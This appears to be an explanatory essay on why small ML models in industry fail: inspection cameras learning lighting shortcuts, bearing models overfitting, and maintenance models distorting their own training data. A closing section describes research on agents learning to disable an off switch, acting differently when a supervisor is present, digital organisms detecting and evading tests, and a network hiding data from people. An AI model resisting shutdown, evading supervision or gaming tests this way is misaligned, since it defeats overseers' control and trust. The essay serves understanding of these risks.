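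The narrower use of "goal" is better for these devices because it distinguishes a device that counteracts repairs from one that only keeps making mistakes, such as a camera that relies on the wrong cue. If hotel staff try to help the overheated room by sending colder water through the cooling coil, the air at the vent drops below 22 degrees, and the controller closes the valve until the air is back at 22. This cancels out the staff's correction, although the controller has no plan and no model of the staff.

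A small controller can be easier to inspect. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains controllers as decision trees, which are chains of simple yes-or-no tests. One tree was trained on a grid game where the goal was repeatedly in the top right corner. People could see from the tree, without designing special test levels, that it had not learned to look for the goal. A new tree trained on randomized levels solved them and was still readable.

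### A lamp that predicts defects

Suppose a factory tests its camera on 1,000 images, half of which show defects. Staff photographed most of the defective parts at a separate bench with a dimmer lamp, so a model that uses only brightness would label 950 of the images correctly and score 95%.

The factory then replaces its lamps, and every part looks bright, so the model passes them all. On a new test with 500 sound parts and 500 defective ones, it scores 50% because it passes the defective parts too. If the new lamps were dim, it would reject every part.

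Training may favour the lamp even if the model can also see the cracks. Suppose visible cracks match the label in 90% of images, and the two cues make their mistakes independently. When the cues disagree, the lamp is right about 68% of the time:

$$\frac{0.95\times0.10}{0.95\times0.10+0.05\times0.90}\approx0.68$$

Following the lamp every time is therefore the most accurate rule, and it is still right 95% of the time, so a model that learned it would have learned what the data supported.

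The test score cannot reveal that the model relies on brightness, because the test images come from the same factory and contain the same pattern. A model that recognizes defects with 95% accuracy gets the same score. On the 50 images where the lighting and the label disagree, the brightness model is always wrong, while the defect model would get about 47 or 48 right if its mistakes were unrelated to lighting. Staff could check those images separately, but only if they had recorded the lighting and thought to look. If the lighting had matched the label every time, no image from the factory would distinguish the two models.

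This is an example of underspecification: several rules fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the model learns. Shah and colleagues explain that the result then depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random initial values of its parameters. Two cameras with the same design, training data and test score can therefore behave differently under new lamps. Choosing a model by its test score doesn't help, and if a factory installs the chosen model in every camera, they will all depend on the lamp in the same way.

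The wrong cues that vision models learn in practice can be hard to notice. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) examines a network that checks used parts. The network wrongly rejected a slightly worn but acceptable cast part, probably because rough surfaces had appeared alongside defects in the training images.

### Inspection cameras in changed conditions

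Many inspection systems train only on images of good parts and flag anything that looks different. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such methods. It measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random defective image above a random sound one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Adding artificial noise, blur, shadows and changes of colour and perspective lowered the eight methods' scores by between 17 and 42 points. The best fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and another fell from 90.7% to 48.6%.

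Real changes lowered the scores less than artificial disturbances did. On photographs of aircraft engine blades with a different background, lighting or camera angle, the same methods lost between 1.6 and 17.1 points, though they had scored only 60% to 85% on the blades to begin with. The artificial disturbances were probably harsher than what happens in most factories in a normal week.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) isolates the effect of lighting by comparing the same kinds of object under regular and changed light. Across three lighting changes, one version of the model lost 0.2 to 6.7 points. A second version lost at most 2.5 points, but up to 9.3 on a separate measure of how well it located the defect. Underexposure lowered the scores, while overexposure made little difference.

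Comparisons between different benchmarks tend to show larger drops, but they are weaker evidence. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) note in *SPARC* that one popular method scores 99.1% on a standard benchmark and 71.0% on the engine blades. The two datasets also differ in their objects, defects and general difficulty, so the 28-point drop does not measure the effect of the new conditions alone.

These detectors fail somewhat differently from the brightness model. They have learned what good parts look like under the old lamp, so a new lamp can make every part look defective. Staff would at least notice the many false alarms. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that most of the methods could also detect changed conditions.

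Han and colleagues' remedy needs only two to eight images of confirmed good parts from the new batch. For each position in the image, it estimates how the network's features vary among these parts, then removes that variation from later images before the detector scores them. It requires no retraining. On two benchmarks with deliberate changes in conditions, it raised AUROC by an average of 13.8 points across the seven detectors whose image scores it could affect. The gains were uneven, with one detector rising from 68.7% to 83.6% on the first benchmark but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on the second. On two benchmarks without such changes, the effects were small and mixed.

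The method doesn't remove changes that are identical in all the confirmed images, so it may help less when a new lamp affects every part in the same way. It could also remove a direction of variation that real defects share.

Systems that learn from labelled defects also have trouble at new sites. *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (2026) describes severe drops in performance when electronics inspection models are used with unfamiliar cameras or lighting, and it set up a competition on the problem. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection*, entered a model trained on images with randomly altered textures and feature statistics to reduce its reliance on them. It scored 0.564 overall, but this score does not show how much the altered images contributed.

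### Bearing models on new bearings and new machines

A model trained to detect bearing faults can learn to recognize individual bearings instead. If recordings from one faulty bearing appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by memorizing that bearing's vibration and its label. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) checked 18 papers published in 2025. Eight had split their recordings at random, nine had split them by operating condition, such as load, and one did not explain its method. None reported keeping the test bearings out of the training set, and 17 of the 18 reported accuracies above 97%. An accuracy such as the 99.98% quoted earlier for rotating machinery therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the training set included the test bearings.

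In earlier studies that used different bearings for training and testing, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60%. Part of that fall might come from having fewer bearings to train on, so Vieira and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and change only the test bearings.

They also show with artificial data how a bad test can make the wrong model look better. Each bearing had three features that indicated faults and one strong feature that identified the bearing. Using only the fault features, the best possible accuracy was 90.3%. On bearings from the training set, logistic regression, a simple model that weighs all the features together, scored higher than that and appeared to be the best model. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better once the training set included at least four bearings. The tree could test only a few features, so it could not memorize many bearings.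 Training on more bearings helped both models.

Diagnosing faults on a different machine is harder still, because bearing size, sensor position and background noise can all change at once. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, combined ten public collections of bearing data. Their model is built around a language model, so it is much larger than most embedded models. It scored 99.4% on the mixed data. When they trained it on nine collections and tested it on the tenth, it scored below 50% in nine of the ten cases, with a low of 20% and a high of 63%. The collections differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much of these drops comes from shortcuts and how much from lost competence.

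The model was better at telling healthy bearings from faulty ones, with accuracies between 63% and 91% on unseen machines. These figures depend partly on how many of the recordings were faulty.

New speeds and loads on a familiar machine caused less trouble as long as they fell within the range of the training data. Accuracy was mostly above 80% within that range but could drop sharply outside it. In one collection, the model scored 88% at an unseen lowest speed and 63% at an unseen highest speed, possibly because fast rotation causes resonances that don't appear in recordings made at lower speeds.

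Techniques designed to make a model ignore differences in operating conditions barely helped. On one collection, ordinary training averaged 71.2% across unseen conditions, and the best of seven such techniques averaged 72.2%. Zou and colleagues' model, which takes speed, load and bearing dimensions as inputs, averaged 82.8%, although the two sets of tests divided the conditions slightly differently.

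A few labelled examples from the new machine helped much more. With five samples of each fault type, under up to three operating conditions, accuracy on the ten unseen collections rose to between 57% and 100%. On the collection where the model had scored 20%, it reached 96%. But a newly installed machine has no faults to record, so a plant would have to wait for breakdowns, damage some bearings on purpose or use recordings from an identical machine.

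## Maintenance models that change the data they learn from

A model that predicts bearing failures learns from records of past failures, and if it works, it makes failures rarer. When it predicts that a bearing will fail, staff replace the bearing, and the maintenance log records no failure. If engineers later train a new model on that log, the new model learns that bearings with those warning signs don't fail. The first model's predictions have caused a distribution shift, just as a new lamp or an unfamiliar machine can.

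### One plant over three years

Suppose a plant has 10,000 machines, and 500 of them would fail each year without repair. 400 of those 500 vibrate in a way the model recognizes. The model flags exactly those 400, and staff successfully repair them all. The log for that year shows 100 failures, none of them among the flagged machines.

In this log, machines with warning signs have a failure rate of 0%, and the other 9,600 have a rate of about 1%. A model trained on it learns that the warning signs are harmless, or even slightly reassuring. If each new model uses only the previous year's log, the plant alternates between good years and bad ones:

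| Year | What the model does | Failures among the 400 with warning signs | Failures among the other 9,600 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before the model | Nothing | 400 | 100 |
| 1 | Flags the 400 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, after retraining on year 1 | Ignores the warning signs | 400 | 100 |
| 3, after retraining on year 2 | Flags the 400 again | 0 | 100 |

Keeping all the old data only delays the problem. After the first year of repairs, half of the cases with warning signs in the combined log are failures, and after the second year, a third are. If the plant repairs only machines with an estimated risk of at least 10%, it stops after ten years of successful repairs, and 400 machines fail in the eleventh year.

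The log also makes the first model look useless, because it shows 400 alarms and no failures after them. A model that flagged 400 machines at random would have the same record. The plant's total number of failures would reveal the difference, because random repairs would prevent only about 20 failures and leave 480. But managers can judge a model by that total only if they know how many machines would have failed without the model.

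A frozen model avoids the loop, but it can't adapt as the machines age or change.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In their theory, the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use. Retraining then means repeatedly finding the model that would have done best on the data its predecessor produced:

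$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is a case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The loss's minimum curvature, $\gamma$, measures how quickly the loss must rise as the model moves away from the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, that factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable model.

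Suppose a group of machines has a 50% risk of failure without servicing and a 10% risk with it. These figures come from *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022), where they describe patients. If the plant services a share of the group equal to the predicted risk $s$, the failure rate is $0.5-0.4s$. The first model learned from unserviced machines, so it predicts 50%. Its successors predict 30%, 38% and 34.8%, converging to about 35.7%. With squared error as the loss, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, so the condition for convergence holds.

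The plant with 10,000 machines does not meet the condition. A tiny change in predicted risk can push the 400 machines across the repair threshold and cut failures from 400 to 0, so no finite $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. According to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), some methods slow retraining to prevent large jumps.

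A stable prediction can still lead to poor maintenance decisions. The prediction of 35.7% matches how often these machines fail under the current policy, but it understates the risk of failure for a machine left unserviced. The plant could cut the failure rate to 10% by servicing all of them.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces. They show that the two are close when the model has little influence on the data and the loss is well behaved. Otherwise they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining settles on the model with the highest loss. Even the performatively optimal model only minimizes prediction error. In the servicing example, the optimal prediction is about 38.9%, and more than a third of the machines still fail.

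*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that doctors who act on an accurate prediction can also bring about the harm it predicted. A plant could do the same if it stopped lubricating machines that the model rated as nearly worn out. The machines would fail, and the logged failures would confirm the prediction.

### Evidence from disks and servers

The best field evidence comes from data centres. In *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict disk and server failures, using data from Alibaba, the storage company Backblaze and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. When a model flags a server, Azure may move customers' work elsewhere or restart the machine, and then nobody can tell whether the server would have failed without the intervention.

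The labelling error here is the reverse of the one in the plant. Flagged cases stayed in the training data labelled as failures, so every false alarm trained the next model to raise more. The researchers divided each dataset into five periods and retrained the model between periods. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures the model catches.

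| Dataset | Fall in F1 with ordinary retraining (points) | Average F1, true labels (%) | Average F1, repaired cases dropped (%) | Average F1, repaired cases weighted (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba disks | 14 | 49.2 | 36.6 | 45.3 |
| Backblaze disks | 8 | 74.3 | 58.9 | 70.2 |
| Azure servers | 21 | 72.5 | 62.2 | 69.3 |

Changes in hardware and workloads could also lower the scores, but they would affect models retrained on the true labels too. Those models' F1 fell by about six points on Azure and rose slightly on both disk datasets, so most of the decline with ordinary retraining seems to come from the labels.

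Dropping the repaired cases removes much of the data the model needs to learn from. Only 19% of Backblaze's failure labels were certain, compared with 61% of Alibaba's. By the last period, models trained without the uncertain cases caught 44% of Backblaze's failures, while models trained on true labels caught 71%.

If 70% of alarms were correct when the true outcomes were still available, the weighting method counts each repaired case as 70% failure and 30% non-failure. In the Azure test, which used more than 500,000 server records from 35 days, this recovered most of the loss and was not very sensitive to the exact weight. A factory would have far fewer failures from which to estimate that weight.

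### Parts that leave service before they fail

Statisticians call a lifetime censored when the record ends before the failure. If staff replace a working bearing after three years, the record shows that it lasted at least that long, but not how much longer it would have lasted. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes that many industrial records are censored because failures are rare, and that discarding these records or counting them as failures biases the estimates.

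Scheduled replacement alone can cause this bias. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) considers a plant that replaces all its machines at fixed intervals. Long-lived machines are the most likely to still be running on replacement day, so the lifetimes that end in failure before then are mostly short. A planner who used only those lifetimes would replace machines too often. The usual correction is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts a replaced machine as surviving until its removal and excludes it afterward.

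That correction assumes that a part's removal is unrelated to how soon it would have failed. A fixed schedule satisfies this assumption, but a good predictive model violates it, because the plant then removes the parts that are about to fail. If the plant repaired its 400 flagged machines on the first day of the year, the estimator would apply the failure rate of the other 9,600 to all the machines. It would estimate that about 104 would have failed without repair, when the true number is 500.

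Removing a bearing early also hides the most informative part of its life. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) models a bearing-like part whose wear grows with the cube of its age, so most of the visible change comes near the end. The first fraction $c$ of the part's life provides $c^5$ of the total information about its condition. Records that stop halfway through life therefore contain about 3% of the information, and engineers would need 32 times as many of them to match complete records. For parts that wear differently, the loss can be much smaller.

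Standard benchmarks can't reveal any of this. NASA's widely used C-MAPSS engine data follow engines until they fail and contain no maintenance, as *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out, so researchers who use the data to study overhauls have to assume what an overhaul does.

### An alignment problem or ordinary statistics

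The plant's operator wants to know which machines would fail if nobody repaired them. Once the model is in use, the log records which machines failed despite the repairs. The loss function hasn't changed, but a model now gets the best score by rating the worst bearings as healthy. The objective is now misspecified, although a check before deployment would have found nothing wrong with it. A more accurate model widens the gap between what the log records and what the operator wants to know, because it prevents more of the failures needed to train the next model.

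A statistician could reply that the model is fine and the engineers have mislabelled their data. Reliability researchers have worked on this problem for decades. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes methods for cases where crews act on signs of an approaching failure. One method assumes that whether maintenance comes in time does not depend on when the part would have failed. Under that assumption, the parts that still fail have typical lifetimes, so analysts can use them to estimate the lifetimes of all the parts.

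The statistician is right about the technique, and the loop requires no new mathematics. But someone still has to specify that the model should predict failure without repair, and make sure the data are sufficient to estimate it. An automatic pipeline that copies failures from the log does neither. Its test scores would not reveal the mistake, because the test labels come from the same log.

### Remedies and their costs

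Recording repairs as repairs is the easiest remedy, and most of the others require it. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system built for Azure that logs each action it takes on a flagged server and the probability with which it chose that action. The log alone doesn't show what would have happened without a repair, but it prevents a successfully repaired machine from being mistaken for one that was healthy all along.

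Inspecting removed parts supplies some of those outcomes. If staff opened all 400 bearings and found the damage, the plant could label them correctly. Azure sends many of its suspect servers to diagnostics, and Levy and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the diagnosis confirmed the suspected fault, which it did for about 79% of predictions. *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, describes a successor, in operation since 2024, that still has technicians test the removed servers. Inspection takes skilled labour, though, and inspectors can't tell from a crack in a bearing whether it would have failed next week or next year.

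The plant can measure how many flagged machines would fail without repair by leaving some of them alone. If it chose 20 of its 400 at random and didn't repair them, all 20 would fail. Each machine had a 1 in 20 chance of being left alone, so each failure counts as 20, which gives an estimate of 400. The plant would have to accept 20 breakdowns a year to get this estimate. Narya sometimes leaves flagged servers alone for the same reason. Levy and colleagues got the best results by reserving 5% of decisions for trying different actions, or 10% when the system flagged fewer than 100 servers a day.

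The number of machines needed to detect the effect of repair depends on how much repair changes the risk. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a formula for the minimum when a plant assigns machines at random to two equal groups. If repair cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, the minimum is about 10 machines per group. If it cuts the risk from 5% to 1%, the minimum is about 140 per group. A reliable trial would need more, because at the minimum the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance.

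Plants may prefer to experiment only on low-risk machines, but this works only if "low-risk" means that a breakdown would cost little. Experiments on machines that the model rates as unlikely to fail provide no information about the machines it flags. A ventilation fan with a spare beside it is a better choice, although the results may not apply to a press or a pump.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the model's predictions from a random group. For machines, this would mean keeping that group on the old maintenance schedule. They prove that, if the true risks keep drifting, the total cost of this approach can grow in proportion to $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the population size, while the cost of never updating the model, or of updating it naively, grows at least in proportion to $N$. Where even one untreated case is unacceptable, as is probably true of aircraft engines and lift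 brakes, they accept that operators must use a worse model.

The last option is to estimate from existing records what would have happened without repair. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) does this with more than 4,000 maintenance contracts. Its model predicts each machine's failures and overhauls at different maintenance frequencies, and the resulting schedules were more cost-effective than those from ordinary prediction. Microsoft's *Deoxys* (2024) also learns the effects of repairs from past records, without new experiments.

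This approach avoids letting machines break down on purpose, but it works only if similar machines were treated differently in the past and the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If staff repaired every flagged machine, there are no unrepaired flagged machines to compare them with, so the estimate depends on guesswork.

A correct estimate of risk doesn't establish how much a repair will help. Levy and colleagues found that 85% of servers with a certain disk error failed within a week, so they expected a large benefit from moving customers' work off them early. A randomized trial found no significant benefit at first, mostly because the disks were already too damaged or failed too quickly for the move to work. After several months, the trial showed a significant benefit of about 28% fewer interruptions from that type of fault.

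## Deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown

A maintenance model that rates worn bearings as healthy can mislead people without any intention to deceive them. Deliberate deception requires all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Camera | Bearing model | Valve controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents an overseer or a test | No, it receives one image of a lighter | No, it receives a stretch of vibration readings | No, although its inputs could reveal that someone has overridden it |
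| Has a goal beyond the current step | No | No | Yes, in the sense that its training counted rewards hours ahead |
| Plans | No | No | No, it turns inputs into a valve opening in a single pass |
| Can change what people believe | Yes, staff trust its verdicts | Yes, planners book repairs on its advice | Slightly, through room temperatures and logs |

No device meets all four conditions. People believe the camera and the bearing model, but neither has a goal that misleading people would serve. Engineers trained each one to give the right answer for a single input, and the answer doesn't affect which input comes next. The valve controller has something closer to a goal, but it doesn't report anything to people.

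Training also does not reward these models for representing an overseer. A network tends to represent something only if doing so improves its score, and a bearing vibrates the same way whoever reads the diagnosis. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the term "situational awareness" for a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as how people will respond to its behaviour. A model that receives only vibration readings has no way to acquire this knowledge.

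A predictive controller plans, but it could plan to change the building manager's beliefs only if an engineer added those beliefs to its model.

### A small network that learned to plan

Deliberate deception requires planning. Research on the puzzle game Sokoban shows that small networks can plan, so their size alone doesn't rule out such deception. In the game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

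Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 1.29 million parameters to play Sokoban in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. That is about 90 times as many parameters as the hotel's temperature forecaster has, but at one byte each they would take up only 1.3 megabytes. The network has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, and the channels carry information from one move to the next.

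The network learned by trial and error. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 0.1 for every step. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for looking ahead.

A network that plays well may be planning, or it may have learned a large set of rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They studied a network of the same design using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal numbers. One probe used the numbers for a single square to predict whether a box would leave that square, and in which direction.

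These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and in some levels a longer path that worked replaced a blocked one. The researchers could also make the network follow a different plan by changing its internal numbers.

In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Editing the network's activations to send a box in a new direction worked for at least one of the three alternative directions in 82.5% of cases. The same kind of edit to the player's route worked in only 20.7% of cases, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, which also suggests the network uses the time to improve a plan.

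*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found the plans without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store parts of routes. A high number on a square means that a box or player there will move in the direction the channel represents. Routes grow one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

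To test whether these channels matter, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing the memory of a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

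The 2024 paper found little evidence that the network compares several plans by their predicted value, though with low confidence. The 2025 paper instead describes competition between routes and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. This goal differs slightly from the reward, because training penalized every step but the path channels don't represent the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first.

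Under either description, the network represents future actions and their results before it acts. It is too big for the smallest microcontrollers but would fit easily on the hotel's gateway computer.

This Sokoban network can't deceive anyone. It receives the colours of tiles and outputs one of four directions, and its reward depends on boxes. There are no people on the board, so representing a person would never have improved its score. A hundred times as many parameters might make it better at Sokoban, but it still couldn't deceive anyone, because deception depends more on what a model represents and can affect than on its size.

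### Power-seeking and a cooling valve

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of the claim that power helps with almost any goal. They define the power of a state $s$ as the system's average ability to earn reward from there, across many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

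Here $V^*_R$ is the highest discounted total reward the system could earn starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the system can no longer influence. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose a system can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places where it can stay. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A place in the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. For a system that maximizes its long-run average reward, shutdown is the best choice for a third of these reward functions. If the room had 99 places to stay, shutdown would be the best choice for 1% of the reward functions.

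The theorem also covers rewards that aren't random. Of all the ways to reassign any reward function's values to different states, at least as many favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, all fully observed, and a system that behaves optimally. It also assumes that the system's own actions determine whether it reaches the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for suboptimal systems, but they don't prove this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes later work, including a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar that a system with a learned goal is also likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

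The theorem doesn't apply to the camera or the bearing model, because their outputs don't determine which state comes next. The valve controller does influence its next state, but none of its actions leads to shutdown or prevents it. A technician can cut its power just as easily with the valve at 20% as at 80%.

The controller also can't gain many options by moving the valve. At ten percentage points per move, the valve can go from shut to fully open in 50 minutes and close again just as fast. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their power differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The hotel's discount factor is 0.98, so if the valve's position were the whole state, the power of positions one step apart would differ by at most 2% of that range.

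A storage tank gives the Darmstadt heating network more options to protect. A half-full tank can charge or discharge, while a full or empty one can do only one. Keeping the tank half full is therefore power-seeking in roughly the theorem's sense, but it is harmless and often good practice.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems about how many reward functions favour staying on are little help in predicting what a particular system will do, because that system has only one reward function. If shutdown is worth 3 to a system and every other state is worth at most 2, the system will shut itself down, even if most ways of reassigning those rewards would favour staying on. The number of reward functions that favour staying on also depends on how the designer defines the states. If a large network of harmless states replaced the single shutdown state,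 the same theorem would imply that most reward functions favour entering that network and never leaving.

These objections are especially strong for small controllers. The hotel controller's reward is a short formula, so engineers can work out what it favours without counting hypothetical alternatives. They still need to check what the controller learned, because that may differ from what the reward favours.

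Thorstad also distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to a system, that the system will pursue it, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Even the first claim means little when applied to the valve controller.

### Learning to avoid an off switch

A system that does not plan can still learn to resist shutdown if people interrupt it during training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. On the way it must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped until the end of the episode. It can disable this stop by taking a detour to a button.

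The researchers tested two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both using networks with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. For A2C, the simpler one, that comes to roughly 20,000 parameters, not many more than the hotel's temperature forecaster has. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong had predicted this difference in theory the year before, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages at most 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owners consider the outdoor work more important. The paper calls a learner safely interruptible if it still learns the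 behaviour that would be best without any further interruptions.

Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the long-run reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching a new state $s'$, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

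Orseau and Armstrong treat interruptions as forced actions and prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Q-learning learns from the best action available in the new state, whatever the system does next, while Sarsa learns from the action that actually follows, even if a person forced it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its learning target uses an action that the system itself would have chosen.

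The proofs require the system to keep exploring every state and action, so some attempts to interrupt it early in training must fail. They also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, are as easy to fix. A2C is one such method, while Rainbow extends Q-learning. Leike and colleagues note that Rainbow's result depended on a small code change that made it learn from the forced action instead of the one it had proposed. An operator who retrains a controller on its own logs therefore needs to record which commands the machine actually carried out.

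The camera and the bearing model can't learn to avoid shutdown, because turning them off has no effect on their loss. The valve controller could learn a mild form of this, because its nightly retraining data would include any periods when staff took over.

Suppose the pipes get noisy when the valve opens past 80%, so staff close it by hand and the room heats up. A controller using an algorithm like Sarsa could learn that opening the valve past 80% leads to a hot room, and stop at 79%. That would suit everyone here, but a controller could also learn to keep a bad setting just below the point where anyone intervenes.

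Hiding the manual switch from the controller may not prevent this. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a system might infer from its other observations that a button exists. The hotel controller receives its recent commands and the valve's actual position, so a mismatch between them could reveal an override. In a group of controllers that learn together, interruptions can also change what the whole group learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to this case.

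None of this lets the valve controller block a separately wired power switch. Making sure the machine itself stops safely is a different engineering problem.

### Passing tests without understanding them

Selection alone can produce misleading behaviour in software, just as it produced the hoverfly's wasp-like stripes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an early case from Charles Ofria's research on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ofria wanted to prevent mutations from making the organisms replicate faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

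Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster in the normal environment. The final fix was to track replication rates along each line of descent and remove any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

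These organisms had no intentions. Mutations produced variants at random, and the test removed those that replicated quickly while it was measuring them.

In another old case, from 2017, Casey Chu and colleagues studied two image translators that trained together. One turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the other turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded them for recovering the original photograph, including details that a street map normally leaves out. The first network learned to store these details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to notice. It did this because training required both a realistic map and an accurate reconstruction, not because it had any reason to hide information from people.

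The small networks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* also learned to behave differently under supervision. The agent could observe whether a supervisor was present, and taking a shortcut carried a 30-point penalty only when one was. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. The supervisor's presence was just another input that helped the networks predict the reward.

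The same thing could happen to a valve controller through ordinary product selection. Suppose an engineer trains 1,000 versions with different random starting values, rejects any that fail to hold the right temperature during a 9 a.m. test, and installs the remaining version that uses the least energy over a simulated month. Fifty versions hold the temperature all day and use 100 units of energy each. One holds it in the morning but lets the rooms get hot in the afternoon, and it uses 80 units. The rest fail the test, so the engineer installs the version that lets the rooms get hot.

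This procedure would select the version that neglects the afternoons. The network doesn't need a concept of a test, because the time of day is already one of its inputs. This outcome requires only that some input distinguishes the test from ordinary use and that worse behaviour outside the test earns a better score.

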